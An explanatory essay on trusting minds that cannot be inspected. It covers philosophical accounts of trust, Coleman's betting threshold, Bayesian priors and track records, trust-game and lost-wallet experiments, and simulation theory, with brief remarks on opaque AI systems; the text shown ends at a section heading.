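# Why people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and what this implies for opaque AI systems

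## What it means to trust a mind that cannot be inspected

Trusting someone means leaving something one values within that person's reach and expecting no harm to come of it. People do this every day with pilots, surgeons and fellow train passengers, whose thoughts they cannot check. Philosophers have asked what trust consists of, economists and sociologists have asked when it is beneficial, and computer scientists have asked how to calculate it for strangers who trade online. The question of trust now extends to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose behavior also has causes that the people relying on them struggle to understand.

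Suppose a couple leaves a two-year-old with a new babysitter after talking to her for ten minutes. They cannot see into her mind, so their confidence rests entirely on outside evidence. They know that babysitters generally behave well, and perhaps they imagine what they would do in her place. She seemed calm, and a neighbour has employed her for a year without trouble. She also has a good local reputation to lose, and hurting children is illegal.

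A mind or system is opaque when an observer cannot inspect or cannot interpret the inner causes of its behaviour. The definition includes interpretation because a scan of the babysitter's brain would give the couple plenty of data but would not help them predict whether she will get up when the child cries.

Without some opacity, there would be little need for trust. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's 1992 argument that only those with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust. She reasoned that an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not. Similarly, a parent who sits in a car outside the house all evening watching a live camera feed has less room to trust the people inside.

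### Trust and reliance

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust, which depends on another person's good will, from mere reliance. One of its examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his good will.

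People often combine trust with reliance. After a poisoner has tampered with food in a local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, and they may also trust the shopkeeper not to want his customers harmed. Baier's working definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", which she extends to vulnerability to a lack of good will.

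Later writers often summarize Baier's view as the claim that broken trust is betrayal and broken reliance is disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and that most of the literature has ignored the milder option. The objection seems right, since a babysitter who lets the child stay up until eleven has let the parents down without betraying them.

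Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion in looking after C and has to work out where that discretion ends. She gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. However much good will he has, he is still untrustworthy as a babysitter. The parents need someone who means well and also understands what they have and have not handed over.

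Economists usually mean something less demanding by trust. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes a purely calculative notion, in which people form subjective probabilities about what others will do. Computer scientists have adopted much the same idea. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) uses trust to indicate the probability that an agent will perform a particular, expected action. On this definition Kant's neighbours trusted him completely, so it loses Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. Other theorists treat trust as a judgement about the other person's interests.

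The probabilistic notion has two advantages. It permits arithmetic, and it applies to anything whose behaviour is uncertain, which Baier's notion may not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones argued in 1996 that one can trust only things that have wills, since only they can have good will. On this view, people can rely on chairs and the weather but cannot trust them. If Jones is right, whether anyone can trust an AI system in the full sense depends on the hard question of whether it has a will. An observer can estimate the probability that it will do a given job properly without answering that question. The two notions are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because good will is one reason the probability of good conduct may be high.

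### Two doubts about other minds

Philosophers have a much older worry about whether we can know other people's minds, which is easy to confuse with the babysitter problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* credits the philosopher Anita Avramides with distinguishing two versions of it. The "thin" problem starts from the fact that people are sometimes wrong about what another person thinks or feels. The "thick" problem starts from a more extreme possibility, descended from Descartes's evil demon. Everyone else might be an automaton that moves as humans move but feels nothing, in which case I am alone in the universe.

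Both problems arise because people mostly know their own thoughts without inferring them from evidence, but can learn what others think only through their behaviour. The traditional reply to the thick problem is the argument from analogy: other people's bodies and actions are similar to our own, so their inner lives are too.

Trust concerns the thin problem of what another person thinks and intends, rather than the thick problem of whether they have a mind at all. A proof that the babysitter has a mind would not help the couple, because careless babysitters and swindlers have minds too. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that even telepathy would not give direct knowledge of another mind, because if I came to have your experiences, they would be mine and no longer yours. He may be right about the thick problem, but a telepathic parent who learned that the babysitter meant to sneak out at nine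 would have learned what they needed to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers long gave little or no thought to whether an answer to the thick problem would help with the thin one.

### When trust pays

How confident do the parents need to be? The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture published in 1981–82, answered by treating trust as a bet. The person deciding weighs three quantities:

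- P, the probability that the other person will prove trustworthy;
- G, the gain if that happens;
- L, the loss if it does not.

Gain and loss are both measured against what would have happened without any trust. Trusting brings G with probability P and costs L with probability 1 − P, so the expected benefit is PG − (1 − P)L. That is positive when P/(1 − P) exceeds L/G, which is how Coleman wrote the rule. Rearranged, the condition is

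P > L / (L + G).

If the couple gains 10 units from a good evening and loses 90 from a bad one, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. On average, they gain 5 units at P = 0.95 and lose 10 at P = 0.8. When the loss is a thousand times the gain, as it may well be with a child, the threshold rises to about 0.999.

Coleman's main case comes from merchant banking. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London bank, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his vessel without cash. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, without any paperwork. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose, but the gain, which was the shipowner's future business, was less definite. If that business was worth, say, £10,000 to the bank, the manager had to be more than 95% sure of repayment to justify the loan. Coleman remarks that P, the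 chance of repayment, is often the least known of the three quantities, which is why information is valuable. A banker collects it to move his estimate of P well above or below the threshold.

Under this rule, whether someone is trustworthy enough depends on what is at stake. The economist Harvey James (2001) points out in *On the Reliability of Trusting* that we may trust only one of two people with equally strong reputations, because more is at stake with the other. The person deciding can also reduce the potential loss (L) without changing the probability that the other person is trustworthy (P). In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer baled hay for a newcomer he had never met, but drove the baler himself to limit the chance of damage to it. Parents who stay within ten minutes of home on a new babysitter's first evening are also reducing their potential loss.

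Coleman's rule assumes a person with no particular aversion to risk, and few parents are like that. James adds that both the rule and a later refinement by Snijders and Keren, which replaced money with the satisfaction or regret that each outcome brings, leave out alternatives to trusting, such as monitoring or insurance. His more serious complaint is that the rule takes P as given. Coleman's formula doesn't explain how to estimate P, and estimating it is most of the difficulty in trusting a stranger.

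### Where the probability comes from

Statisticians have a standard way of calculating such a number. They start with a prior, which is what an observer believes about how someone is likely to behave before seeing them act. The couple has never seen this babysitter work, so they base their prior on a reference class, a group she belongs to whose behaviour they know something about, such as babysitters or local students. As she works for them, she acquires a track record, which is her own observed past behaviour. The couple uses that record to update their prior, and the result is the posterior, the belief they ought to hold after taking the record into account.

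For acts that are simply good or bad, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It is a curve over all the values between 0 and 1 that the babysitter's true rate of good conduct might take, and its average is a/(a + b). *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) gives the two numbers a plain meaning: a is the number of good interactions that the observer expects in advance, and b the number of bad ones. After s good acts and f bad ones, the average becomes

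(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The estimate is the share of evenings that went well, counting the real and imaginary ones together. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, shows that this is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed success rate. The observed rate is weighted by the number of observations and the prior by a + b, which Cook calls its effective sample size.

Suppose the couple thinks that about 19 in 20 evenings with local babysitters go well, and holds this view as firmly as if they had watched 20 of this babysitter's evenings themselves. Their prior is Beta(19, 1). A second couple is new to the country and has no idea what to expect, so their prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Both couples then see the same evenings.

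| Evenings seen | Prior Beta(19, 1) | Prior Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 good | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 5 good, 1 bad | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 5 good, 2 bad | 0.89 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the first couple hires her at once and keeps hiring her until the second bad evening. The newcomers would need nine good evenings in a row to pass the threshold, but under their own rule they would never hire her for the first. So when the babysitter has little or no track record, the decision depends almost entirely on the prior, and she can't build a record until someone takes a chance on her.

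The prior's influence fades as evidence builds up. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, illustrates this with people estimating what share of films pass a test of how they represent women. Two of them start from the same very optimistic prior, Beta(14, 1), and both find that about 46% of the films they check pass. The one who checks 13 films ends with an estimate of 71%, while the one who checks 99 ends at 53%, much closer to the share she observed.

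Choosing a and b takes judgement. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, another chapter of *Bayes Rules!*, turns the results of thirty election polls, centred on 45% support for a candidate, into a Beta(45, 55) prior. The average of the polls determines the ratio of a to b, and their spread determines the sum a + b. A prior about a person can be set in the same way from a reference class. If babysitters differ widely from one another, a + b should be small, even for a parent who has heard about thousands of them, because the average babysitter is then a poor guide to this one.

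Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed the same formula for rating strangers in online commerce. From a flat prior, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a rating of 8/10. The formula assumes that each act is an independent draw at a fixed rate, so it cannot represent a seller whose honesty depends on the price. The paper describes such a case, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising one another and by making honest sales first.

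### The trust game

Economists study these decisions in the laboratory with the trust game, also known as the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the usual rules:

1. Two players who do not know each other's identity receive $10 each.
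2. The first player sends any part of the $10, or nothing, to the second.
3. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends.
4. The second player sees the amount and returns as much or as little as he or she likes. The game then ends.

If the first player sends all $10, it triples to $30, and the second player, who also began with $10, now has $40. Returning $15 would leave the first player with $15 and the second with $25, both more than they began with. But a second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing, so both stay at $10.

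Coleman's threshold applies to a first player who sends $10 and expects either $15 back or nothing. The player stands to gain $5 or lose $10, so sending the money is worthwhile on average if the chance of an honest partner is above two-thirds.

Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to remove the usual reasons for trust. The players interacted only once and made no contract, and a double-blind procedure kept every decision anonymous. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that neither reputation nor fear of punishment could therefore sustain the exchange. The first player could rely only on expectations about people in general. Money sent is still an imperfect measure of trust, since a generous player might send some without expecting anything back. Experimenters can check for this with a control version in which the second player cannot return money, so anything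 the first player sends is a gift.

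## What people know about how others usually behave

The first players in Berg's experiment could rely only on their expectations about people in general, and parents hiring a new babysitter are in much the same position. But both groups have dealt with other people all their lives, so their expectations rest on a good deal of experience.

### From many records to one stranger

Statisticians use a hierarchical model to turn the records of many people into a prior about one more. In a model of local babysitters, each babysitter's reliability is the long-run share of her evenings that go well. The upper level of the model treats each reliability as a draw from a population distribution, such as a Beta distribution. The lower level treats each evening as going well with a probability equal to that babysitter's reliability.

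Suppose a parents' group has recorded 20 evenings for each of several hundred babysitters, and 95% of all the evenings went well. Even if the babysitters were all equally reliable, luck would give their individual success rates a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 5 percentage points. Any spread beyond that reflects real differences between babysitters, and the model uses it to set a and b.

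| Spread of observed success rates | Population distribution | Forecast for a new babysitter | Forecast after one bad evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Everyone at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 points | Beta(19, 1) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 11 points | Beta(3.6, 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.75 |

In all three towns, parents should expect the same of a new babysitter's first evening. How much one bad evening should worry them depends on the town. Where babysitters vary a lot, a bad evening strongly suggests that they have hired a bad one.

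These records don't include the new babysitter, so the couple can apply the population distribution to her only if they can treat her as a typical draw from it. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, a term they associate with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It holds if the couple could swap her with any babysitter in the records without changing any of their probabilities. They can believe that babysitters differ, as long as they know nothing that marks this one as better or worse than the rest. The condition fails if she answered an advertisement that promised not to check references, because such an advertisement is likely to attract people with bad ones.

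The usual reason for treating one person's record as evidence about another is that they belong to the same kind, so the same causes produce their behaviour. Most people feel some distress when a small child cries, and would be ashamed to have neglected one. If those feelings kept the recorded babysitters reliable, they will probably do the same for the next one. A prior is therefore a track record earned by other people, and using it depends on the likeness between them and the new person. The formula would produce a number even if someone pooled the records of babysitters and smoke alarms, so the arithmetic can't check whether that likeness exists.

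### What people expect from strangers in the laboratory

Few people have records like those of the parents' group. They rely on memory, gossip, the news and partly on what they would do themselves, so their priors could easily be wrong. *Measuring Trust*, a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, points out that the amount a player returns in the trust game, given the amount received, measures trustworthiness. Researchers can therefore use the game to check people's priors.

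*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combines 162 replications of Berg's game, with more than 23,000 participants. First players sent less when payment was random, when they played with a simulated partner, and when the game took place in Africa. Second players returned less if they were students, if they had to play both roles, or if the experimenter multiplied the money by a smaller number. The double-blind procedure did not significantly change behaviour, so people were probably not being generous merely because an experimenter might find out.

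Any estimate of how trustworthy strangers are therefore depends heavily on how the experiment is run. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper on 84 trust games, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to differences in experimental procedure. Someone who compared two countries' results without checking the procedures could easily attribute to the people a difference that came from the procedures.

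Sending money was not reliably profitable either. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that first players lost money on average in Berg's original experiment and in many later studies. Since the experimenter tripled the money sent, second players in these experiments must have returned, on average, less than a third of what they received.

*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a version of the game in which the second player faces a simpler choice. The first player has $5 and either keeps it or hands all of it to an anonymous partner. If the first player hands it over, the $5 becomes $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything. In two studies that Fetchenhauer and Dunning published in 2009, players put the chance of getting money back at 45% and 59% on average, but 79% and 90% of partners chose to return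 it. These partners could not return a token amount, which may be part of why they look so much more trustworthy than Berg's.

Under Coleman's rule, a player who can gain $5 or lose $5 should trust a partner whose chance of being honest is above one half. In the first study, handing over the money was worth $7.90 on average, compared with $5 for keeping it. But players who put the chance of honesty at 45% should have expected only $4.50, and most people also dislike risk. When the researchers asked players what chance of winning they would need before betting $5 on a lottery to win $10, the average answers were 62% and 75%. The researchers compared the chance each player required with the chance of honesty that player expected, and calculated that only 30% should have trusted their partner. Yet 64% did so in the first study and 56% in the second.

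So people underestimated how trustworthy strangers were but trusted them anyway. Dunning and colleagues explain this as obedience to a norm. Keeping the money implies that the partner is dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult even a stranger's character. In later experiments, trust did not fall when players could decide in complete privacy, so they were not trusting just to gain a good reputation. People were also no more willing to bet on a coin flip when a win would pay somebody else too, which makes simple generosity an unlikely explanation. The researchers also gave the same people a trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs, in which both players choose at the same moment. Across two studies, 63% and 56% trusted in the first game, but only 31% and 36% cooperated in the second. Many participants looked puzzled when told that the two situations were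 largely equivalent.

Medical News Today reported another experiment in which students could keep $5, trust a partner to share, or hand over the money and let a coin flip decide who got it. Of the students, 54% trusted the partner and only 22% chose the coin. In a related experiment, participants estimated the chance of getting anything back from a partner at 37%, well below the coin's 50%.

Other economists have found that people are warier of human partners than of lotteries. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked participants how likely a win would have to be for them to take a risk. The average answer was 37% for a lottery and 54% when the outcome depended on another person. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the difference to "betrayal aversion", the idea that being cheated hurts more than being unlucky. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) note in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*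 that a later study only partly replicated this. The two results may also be compatible, because turning down a particular partner insults that person, while naming an acceptable level of risk in advance does not.

Either way, how people treat strangers is a poor guide to what they believe about them. The 2009 players expected far too little trustworthiness from strangers, but many avoided the consequences of that mistake because politeness led them to trust anyway.

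### Why the pessimism lasts

Such a large error can persist through a lifetime of meeting strangers because people collect the evidence selectively. They find out when they have trusted a cheat, but usually never learn that someone they refused to trust was honest. The newcomers who would never hire their first babysitter had the same problem.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in 2010 with 120 people, according to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports that the underestimation disappeared in a simulated series of trust games when players learned what every partner would have done, including the partners they had not trusted. It also suggests that the pessimism may have evolved because misplaced trust did more harm than missed opportunities. Even if so, complete information was enough to remove the bias in the experiment.

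### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, they told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a grocery list, a key and business cards with a local man's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited up to 100 days for an email to the supposed owner.

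Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Reporting rates were higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries and were not significantly lower in any. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held $94.15, and employees reported those most often.

The team then asked 299 ordinary people and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results, and promised the ordinary people a bonus for accuracy.

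| Money in the wallet | Reported (US, UK and Poland) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Among the public, 64% wrongly predicted that reporting would fall as the money increased, and only 18% predicted that it would rise. Economists did better, but 49% still predicted a fall and 29% a rise. Further questions suggested that people had overestimated self-interest and given little weight to how much a finder would dislike feeling like a thief.

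Cohn and colleagues have reasonable evidence that this dislike matters. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it contained. Employees were also 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner, so concern for the owner matters too. Security cameras, witnesses and differences in American lost-property laws did not explain the effect of money. Over 98% of the money in the wallets the researchers collected was still there.

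However, the finders were all employees at a counter, so the experiment cannot show what passers-by do with a wallet they find in the street, as Scientific American noted. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, suggested that the assistant's apparent honesty in not keeping the wallet may have prompted the employee to be honest too. Both are reasons to doubt that the same reporting rates would hold elsewhere. They are weaker objections to the finding that money raised those rates, since the assistants behaved the same way with every wallet.

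According to World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing*, people are far too pessimistic about strangers in general. It compares the return rate for the wallets that contained money with a 2019 poll that asked people how likely a stranger would be to return something valuable they had lost. Actual returns were 1.83 times the expected rate. In Toronto, people expected 23% of wallets to come back, and over 80% did. An experimenter who dropped 200 wallets in 20 North American cities, where ordinary passers-by could find them, got two-thirds back, while the expected rate among Americans was 34%.

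The 1.83 figure is approximate because the poll offered only three answers, "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" and "very likely", which the researchers coded as 0, 0.5 and 1. Someone who thought the chance was 70% and chose "somewhat likely" was counted as expecting 50%. *Measuring Trust* used a more direct method, in which participants put a price on having an experimenter drop an envelope addressed to them and containing $10. Cohn and colleagues collected predictions as percentages, and these were not pessimistic overall. Averaged over the three amounts, the public predicted a rate of 64%, while the actual rate across the three countries was 60%. People probably underestimate strangers, as both the trust games and the dropped wallets suggest, but the size of the error depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

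People underestimate how often strangers return lost wallets, but they are better at judging which countries have higher return rates. The World Happiness Report finds a correlation of 0.62 between expected and actual returns across countries in the 40-country experiment, so expectations account for a little under two-fifths of the variation between countries. In Sweden, Denmark and Norway, people expected 47% of wallets to be returned and 81% were. Elsewhere, people expected 28% and 47% were. A smaller comparison, based on wallets that *Reader's Digest* dropped in one city in each of 16 countries, gave a correlation of only 0.19.

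### Whether "most people can be trusted"

For decades, pollsters have asked people whether they trust strangers. In the latest large survey, Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025), 83% of Swedes said that most people can be trusted, compared with 55% of Americans and 14% of Turks. The median was 59% in the 16 high-income countries surveyed and 27% in the nine middle-income ones.

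Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* reports a much lower share of trusting Americans, which fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018 and was again 34% in 2023–24. The wording probably explains much of the gap between 34% and 55%. In the 2025 survey, the alternative answer was that most people can't be trusted. In the traditional question, quoted in full in Brown and Horowitz's *Rethinking the Classic Social Trust Question Wording* (2019), it is "you can't be too careful in dealing with people." Someone can believe both that most people are honest and that one can't be too careful. For example, a parent may think 95% of babysitters are reliable but need that figure to be 99.9% before leaving a child with one. The traditional question therefore mixes what people expect of others with how much they have to lose.

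Even the newer question measures more than beliefs about other people's character. Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform* reports that only 20% of Kenyans said that most people can be trusted, but 72% rated the morality of people in their country as good, so at least half of Kenyans gave the good rating without saying that most people can be trusted. Answers can also change faster than behavior plausibly does. In Indonesia, the share saying that most people can be trusted rose from 41% to 53% in one year. Survey answers are still related to behavior. An analysis of the *Reader's Digest* wallets from the 1990s, cited by World Happiness Report, found a correlation of 0.65 between a country's level of trust in surveys and the rate at which wallets were returned there.

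Trust also differs between groups in the same country. In Israel, 53% of Jewish adults but 32% of Arab adults said that most people can be trusted, and in Brazil, 29% of White adults but 12% of Black adults said so. Pew Research Center suggests that people learn whom to trust partly from how others have treated them, and that some groups face discrimination more often. If strangers treat two people differently, their priors can differ and both be accurate, because each prior is about how others usually behave towards someone like them.

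### Knowing people in general and knowing one person

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach pointed out that just knowing how people usually behave can make someone look like a good judge of character. Researchers at the time tested judges by asking them to predict how several people would answer a questionnaire, and then added up the errors. Cronbach showed that the total mixed several abilities together. One was stereotype accuracy, or knowing how the average person answers each question. Another was differential accuracy, or knowing who scores higher or lower than others on a particular question. A judge could do well without having met any of the people by predicting the average answers for everyone.

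The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz later built this distinction into a statistical model of first impressions. For each trait,

rating = constant + D × (this person's score − average score) + N × average score + error.

D measures distinctive accuracy, which is how well the rater detects what sets a person apart. N measures normative accuracy, which is how closely the ratings follow the average person's profile. A rater who gives everyone the average profile has an N of 1 and a D of 0. Both scores rely on people's descriptions of themselves, sometimes combined with descriptions by those who know them well, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those reports.

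In a 2010 experiment by Biesanz and two colleagues, strangers talked for three minutes and then rated each other. They picked up some of what made the other person distinctive, especially if that person was good-looking. But in studies of this kind, normative accuracy (N) is usually much larger than distinctive accuracy (D). In another 2010 experiment, by Biesanz and Lauren Human, people who were trying to be accurate had a higher D and a lower N than people without that goal. Looking harder for what is distinctive about someone seems to make people rely less on what they know about people in general, which can be a mistake when they have known the person for only three minutes.

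A high N reflects both what a rater knows about people and how well the rater thinks of them. Most people describe themselves as fairly honest, kind and dependable, so the average profile is flattering, and a rater who thinks well of everyone will match it without knowing much about people. After a ten-minute chat, then, most of the parents' picture of the babysitter is a picture of people in general, influenced by how much they liked her. That picture may still be accurate enough to act on, since most babysitters are fine, but it won't help much in spotting one who isn't.

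### Which group does she belong to?

Using the hierarchical model requires choosing a population, and every person belongs to many. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century. Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belonged to both the group of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the group of people with consumption, and the two groups had different death rates.

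The wallet experiment shows that the choice of comparison group can determine whether someone trusts a stranger. Suppose someone will leave a wallet with money in it at a counter only if the chance of its return is above one half. The return rate across all 40 countries was 51%, so the owner would leave the wallet. If the owner knows only that the country is not one of the three Nordic ones, the rate is 47% and the owner would not leave it. Cohn and colleagues found that average rates in individual countries ranged from 14% to 76%, so knowing the country could raise or lower the estimate considerably.

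The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrow classes have few members, and the narrowest contains only the babysitter herself, who has no record yet. Hierarchical models offer a better compromise because they can have more than two levels. A statistician can group employees by city and cities by country, then pull the estimate for a city with few observations towards the national average. The statistician no longer has to pick a single class, but still has to decide which groupings to include, and no formula can do that without some idea of what causes the behaviour.

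Some regularities also hold across more countries than others. A visitor who expected Peruvians to return wallets as often as Danes do might be badly mistaken, but one who expected wallets with more money to be returned at least as often as empty ones would have been right in nearly every country studied. Money changed the return rate by roughly the same amount in countries with low and high levels of honesty. This is some evidence that people are alike in the way the prior assumes, though the likeness is more useful for predicting how people respond to a change than for predicting how honest they are.

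### Judging individuals by their group

Groupings that seem relevant can turn out to be useless. *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes from the trust game, started from two theories that predicted men would be more trusting and women more trustworthy. Men did send more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But there was no significant difference in trustworthiness, which is what a first player needs to know about, so anyone who preferred female partners because of these theories would have gained nothing.

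Even a real difference between group averages is a poor guide to individuals if people within each group vary widely, and using a cut-off makes this problem worse. Suppose that babysitters from one part of town are reliable on 96% of evenings and those from another part on 94%, and that parents require 95%. The parents will hire only from the first group, although the two groups are almost the same. Since they never see babysitters from the second group at work, they won't find out if their estimate for that group was too low.

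Some philosophers think such judgements can be unjust even when the statistics are right. They often discuss the case of John Hope Franklin, a black historian. In 1995 he gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member, and a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the black men in the building worked there, her guess had some statistical support, but she still wronged him. One response is that she was careless with the evidence because, as Franklin told her, all the club's attendants were in uniform and he was not. On this view, people can correct a crude prior by looking at the individual, and this better reasoning would also have been fairer to Franklin.

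That reply works for Franklin, but sometimes there is no uniform to look for. The parents may know almost nothing about a new babysitter except where she lives. Ignoring a real difference between neighborhoods would make their judgment slightly less accurate, while using it would put the whole burden on people who have done nothing wrong. When the difference is small, the parents can do better by keeping the first evening short and staying close to home than by sorting applicants by where they live. More applicants then pass the threshold, and the parents begin to learn about the babysitter herself.

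## Using one's own mind as a model of another's

Before the babysitter's first evening, the couple can imagine being in her place when the child starts crying upstairs during a good film. They would go up, so they expect that she will too. This takes little effort and requires no records of other babysitters, but it is useful only if her mind works enough like theirs.

### Making someone else's decision

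Philosophers call this method simulation. It means predicting another mind by running one's own decision-making on that person's supposed beliefs and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know what her opponent will do next. She proceeds in three steps:

1. She imagines having the opponent's position, beliefs and goals, and sets her own aside.
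2. She lets her ordinary decision-making work on these pretended beliefs and goals until it produces a move.
3. She attributes that move to the opponent.

In the second step her decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that she doesn't act on the decision. For example, someone who imagines wanting a beer and believing that the café in front of him sells it will decide to walk in, just as he would if he really had that desire and belief, but he stays where he is.

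Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the modern version of the theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders. They disagree about the details. On Goldman's account, the simulator looks inward after the second step, recognises the result as a decision, a belief or a fear, and only then attributes it to the other person. Gordon thinks the inward look is unnecessary. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To find out what else Tom believes, I imagine being Tom and ask whether Fido enjoys watching television. I answer by thinking about Fido, without inspecting my own mind. Heal restricts simulation to reasoning. On her view, we can use it to predict that someone who wants sushi, and believes she can order it by phone, will call the restaurant, but not to predict what a drug will do to her, because drugs don't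 work by giving people reasons.

The rival view is that people predict one another with a theory, a body of rules about minds. One such rule is that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. People can use these rules without being able to state them. Some defenders of this view think children construct the theory much as scientists do, by testing hypotheses, while others think much of it is innate. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or build a model of the plane and test it. Simulation resembles the second method, except that the predictor's own mind already serves as the model.

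Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is a form of theorizing. If I imagine being a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much physics I know, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is too unlike a bridge to serve as a model of one, but that two people are similar enough for the same process to give the same result in both. Frank Jackson then argued that simulation still depends on theory, since the simulator has to assume that people are psychologically alike. One answer is that simulation can succeed because people are alike, even if the simulator has never thought about it, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, without any knowledge of chemistry.

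I think the salt reply explains how people make predictions. But the couple must also decide how much to rely on their prediction, and for that they do need the premise Jackson identified. If they have no reason to believe that the babysitter's mind works like theirs, they have no reason to treat their own reaction to a crying child as evidence of how she would react.

### Generalising from one case

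In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave the argument from analogy a causal form. He knew that in his own case, having a body like other people's was a condition of having feelings, and that his feelings caused behaviour like theirs. He inferred that other people had feelings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the standard objections to this argument. The most relevant here is that Mill generalised from a single case. Someone who opens one box in a warehouse and finds a watch has little reason to conclude that every box contains a watch.

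Alec Hyslop defends the argument using the principle that like causes have like effects. If physical states of my body cause my fear, then the same physical states in someone else will cause fear in them. One case can then be enough, just as a chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one piece of pure copper does not need to melt the rest. Hyslop warns against relying on the reverse principle, that like effects have like causes. It is false, since either a fire or burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm. Similarly, the babysitter may smile for different reasons from the couple's.

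This reply depends entirely on the two people having a shared cognitive architecture, meaning the mental machinery that humans have in common through biology and development, such as emotions, drives and ways of reasoning. The couple can be confident that the babysitter has most of it, because she has a human body and was once a human child. That is a good reason to think that burning her hand would hurt, but a weaker reason to think that she would be ashamed of ignoring a crying child, because people vary much more in their consciences than in their response to burns.

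Robert Pargetter (1984) tried to avoid relying on the single case of one's own mind. He argued that other people's minds are the best explanation of their behaviour, just as electrons are the best explanation of certain experimental results. He considered three alternatives and found them all implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that only my behaviour has mental causes, and that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine. His argument has the attraction of also applying to animals and to people who think and feel very differently from oneself.

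That breadth makes it less useful for trust. I may have excellent reasons to believe that an octopus has a mind and still be unable to predict what it will do by imagining myself in its place. The same would be true of an AI system with a mind unlike mine. Andrew Melnyk has also argued that behaviour is not enough evidence of another mind without knowledge of one's own case. If he is right, even Pargetter's argument needs the appeal to one's own case that Mill's relies on.

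### A sample of one

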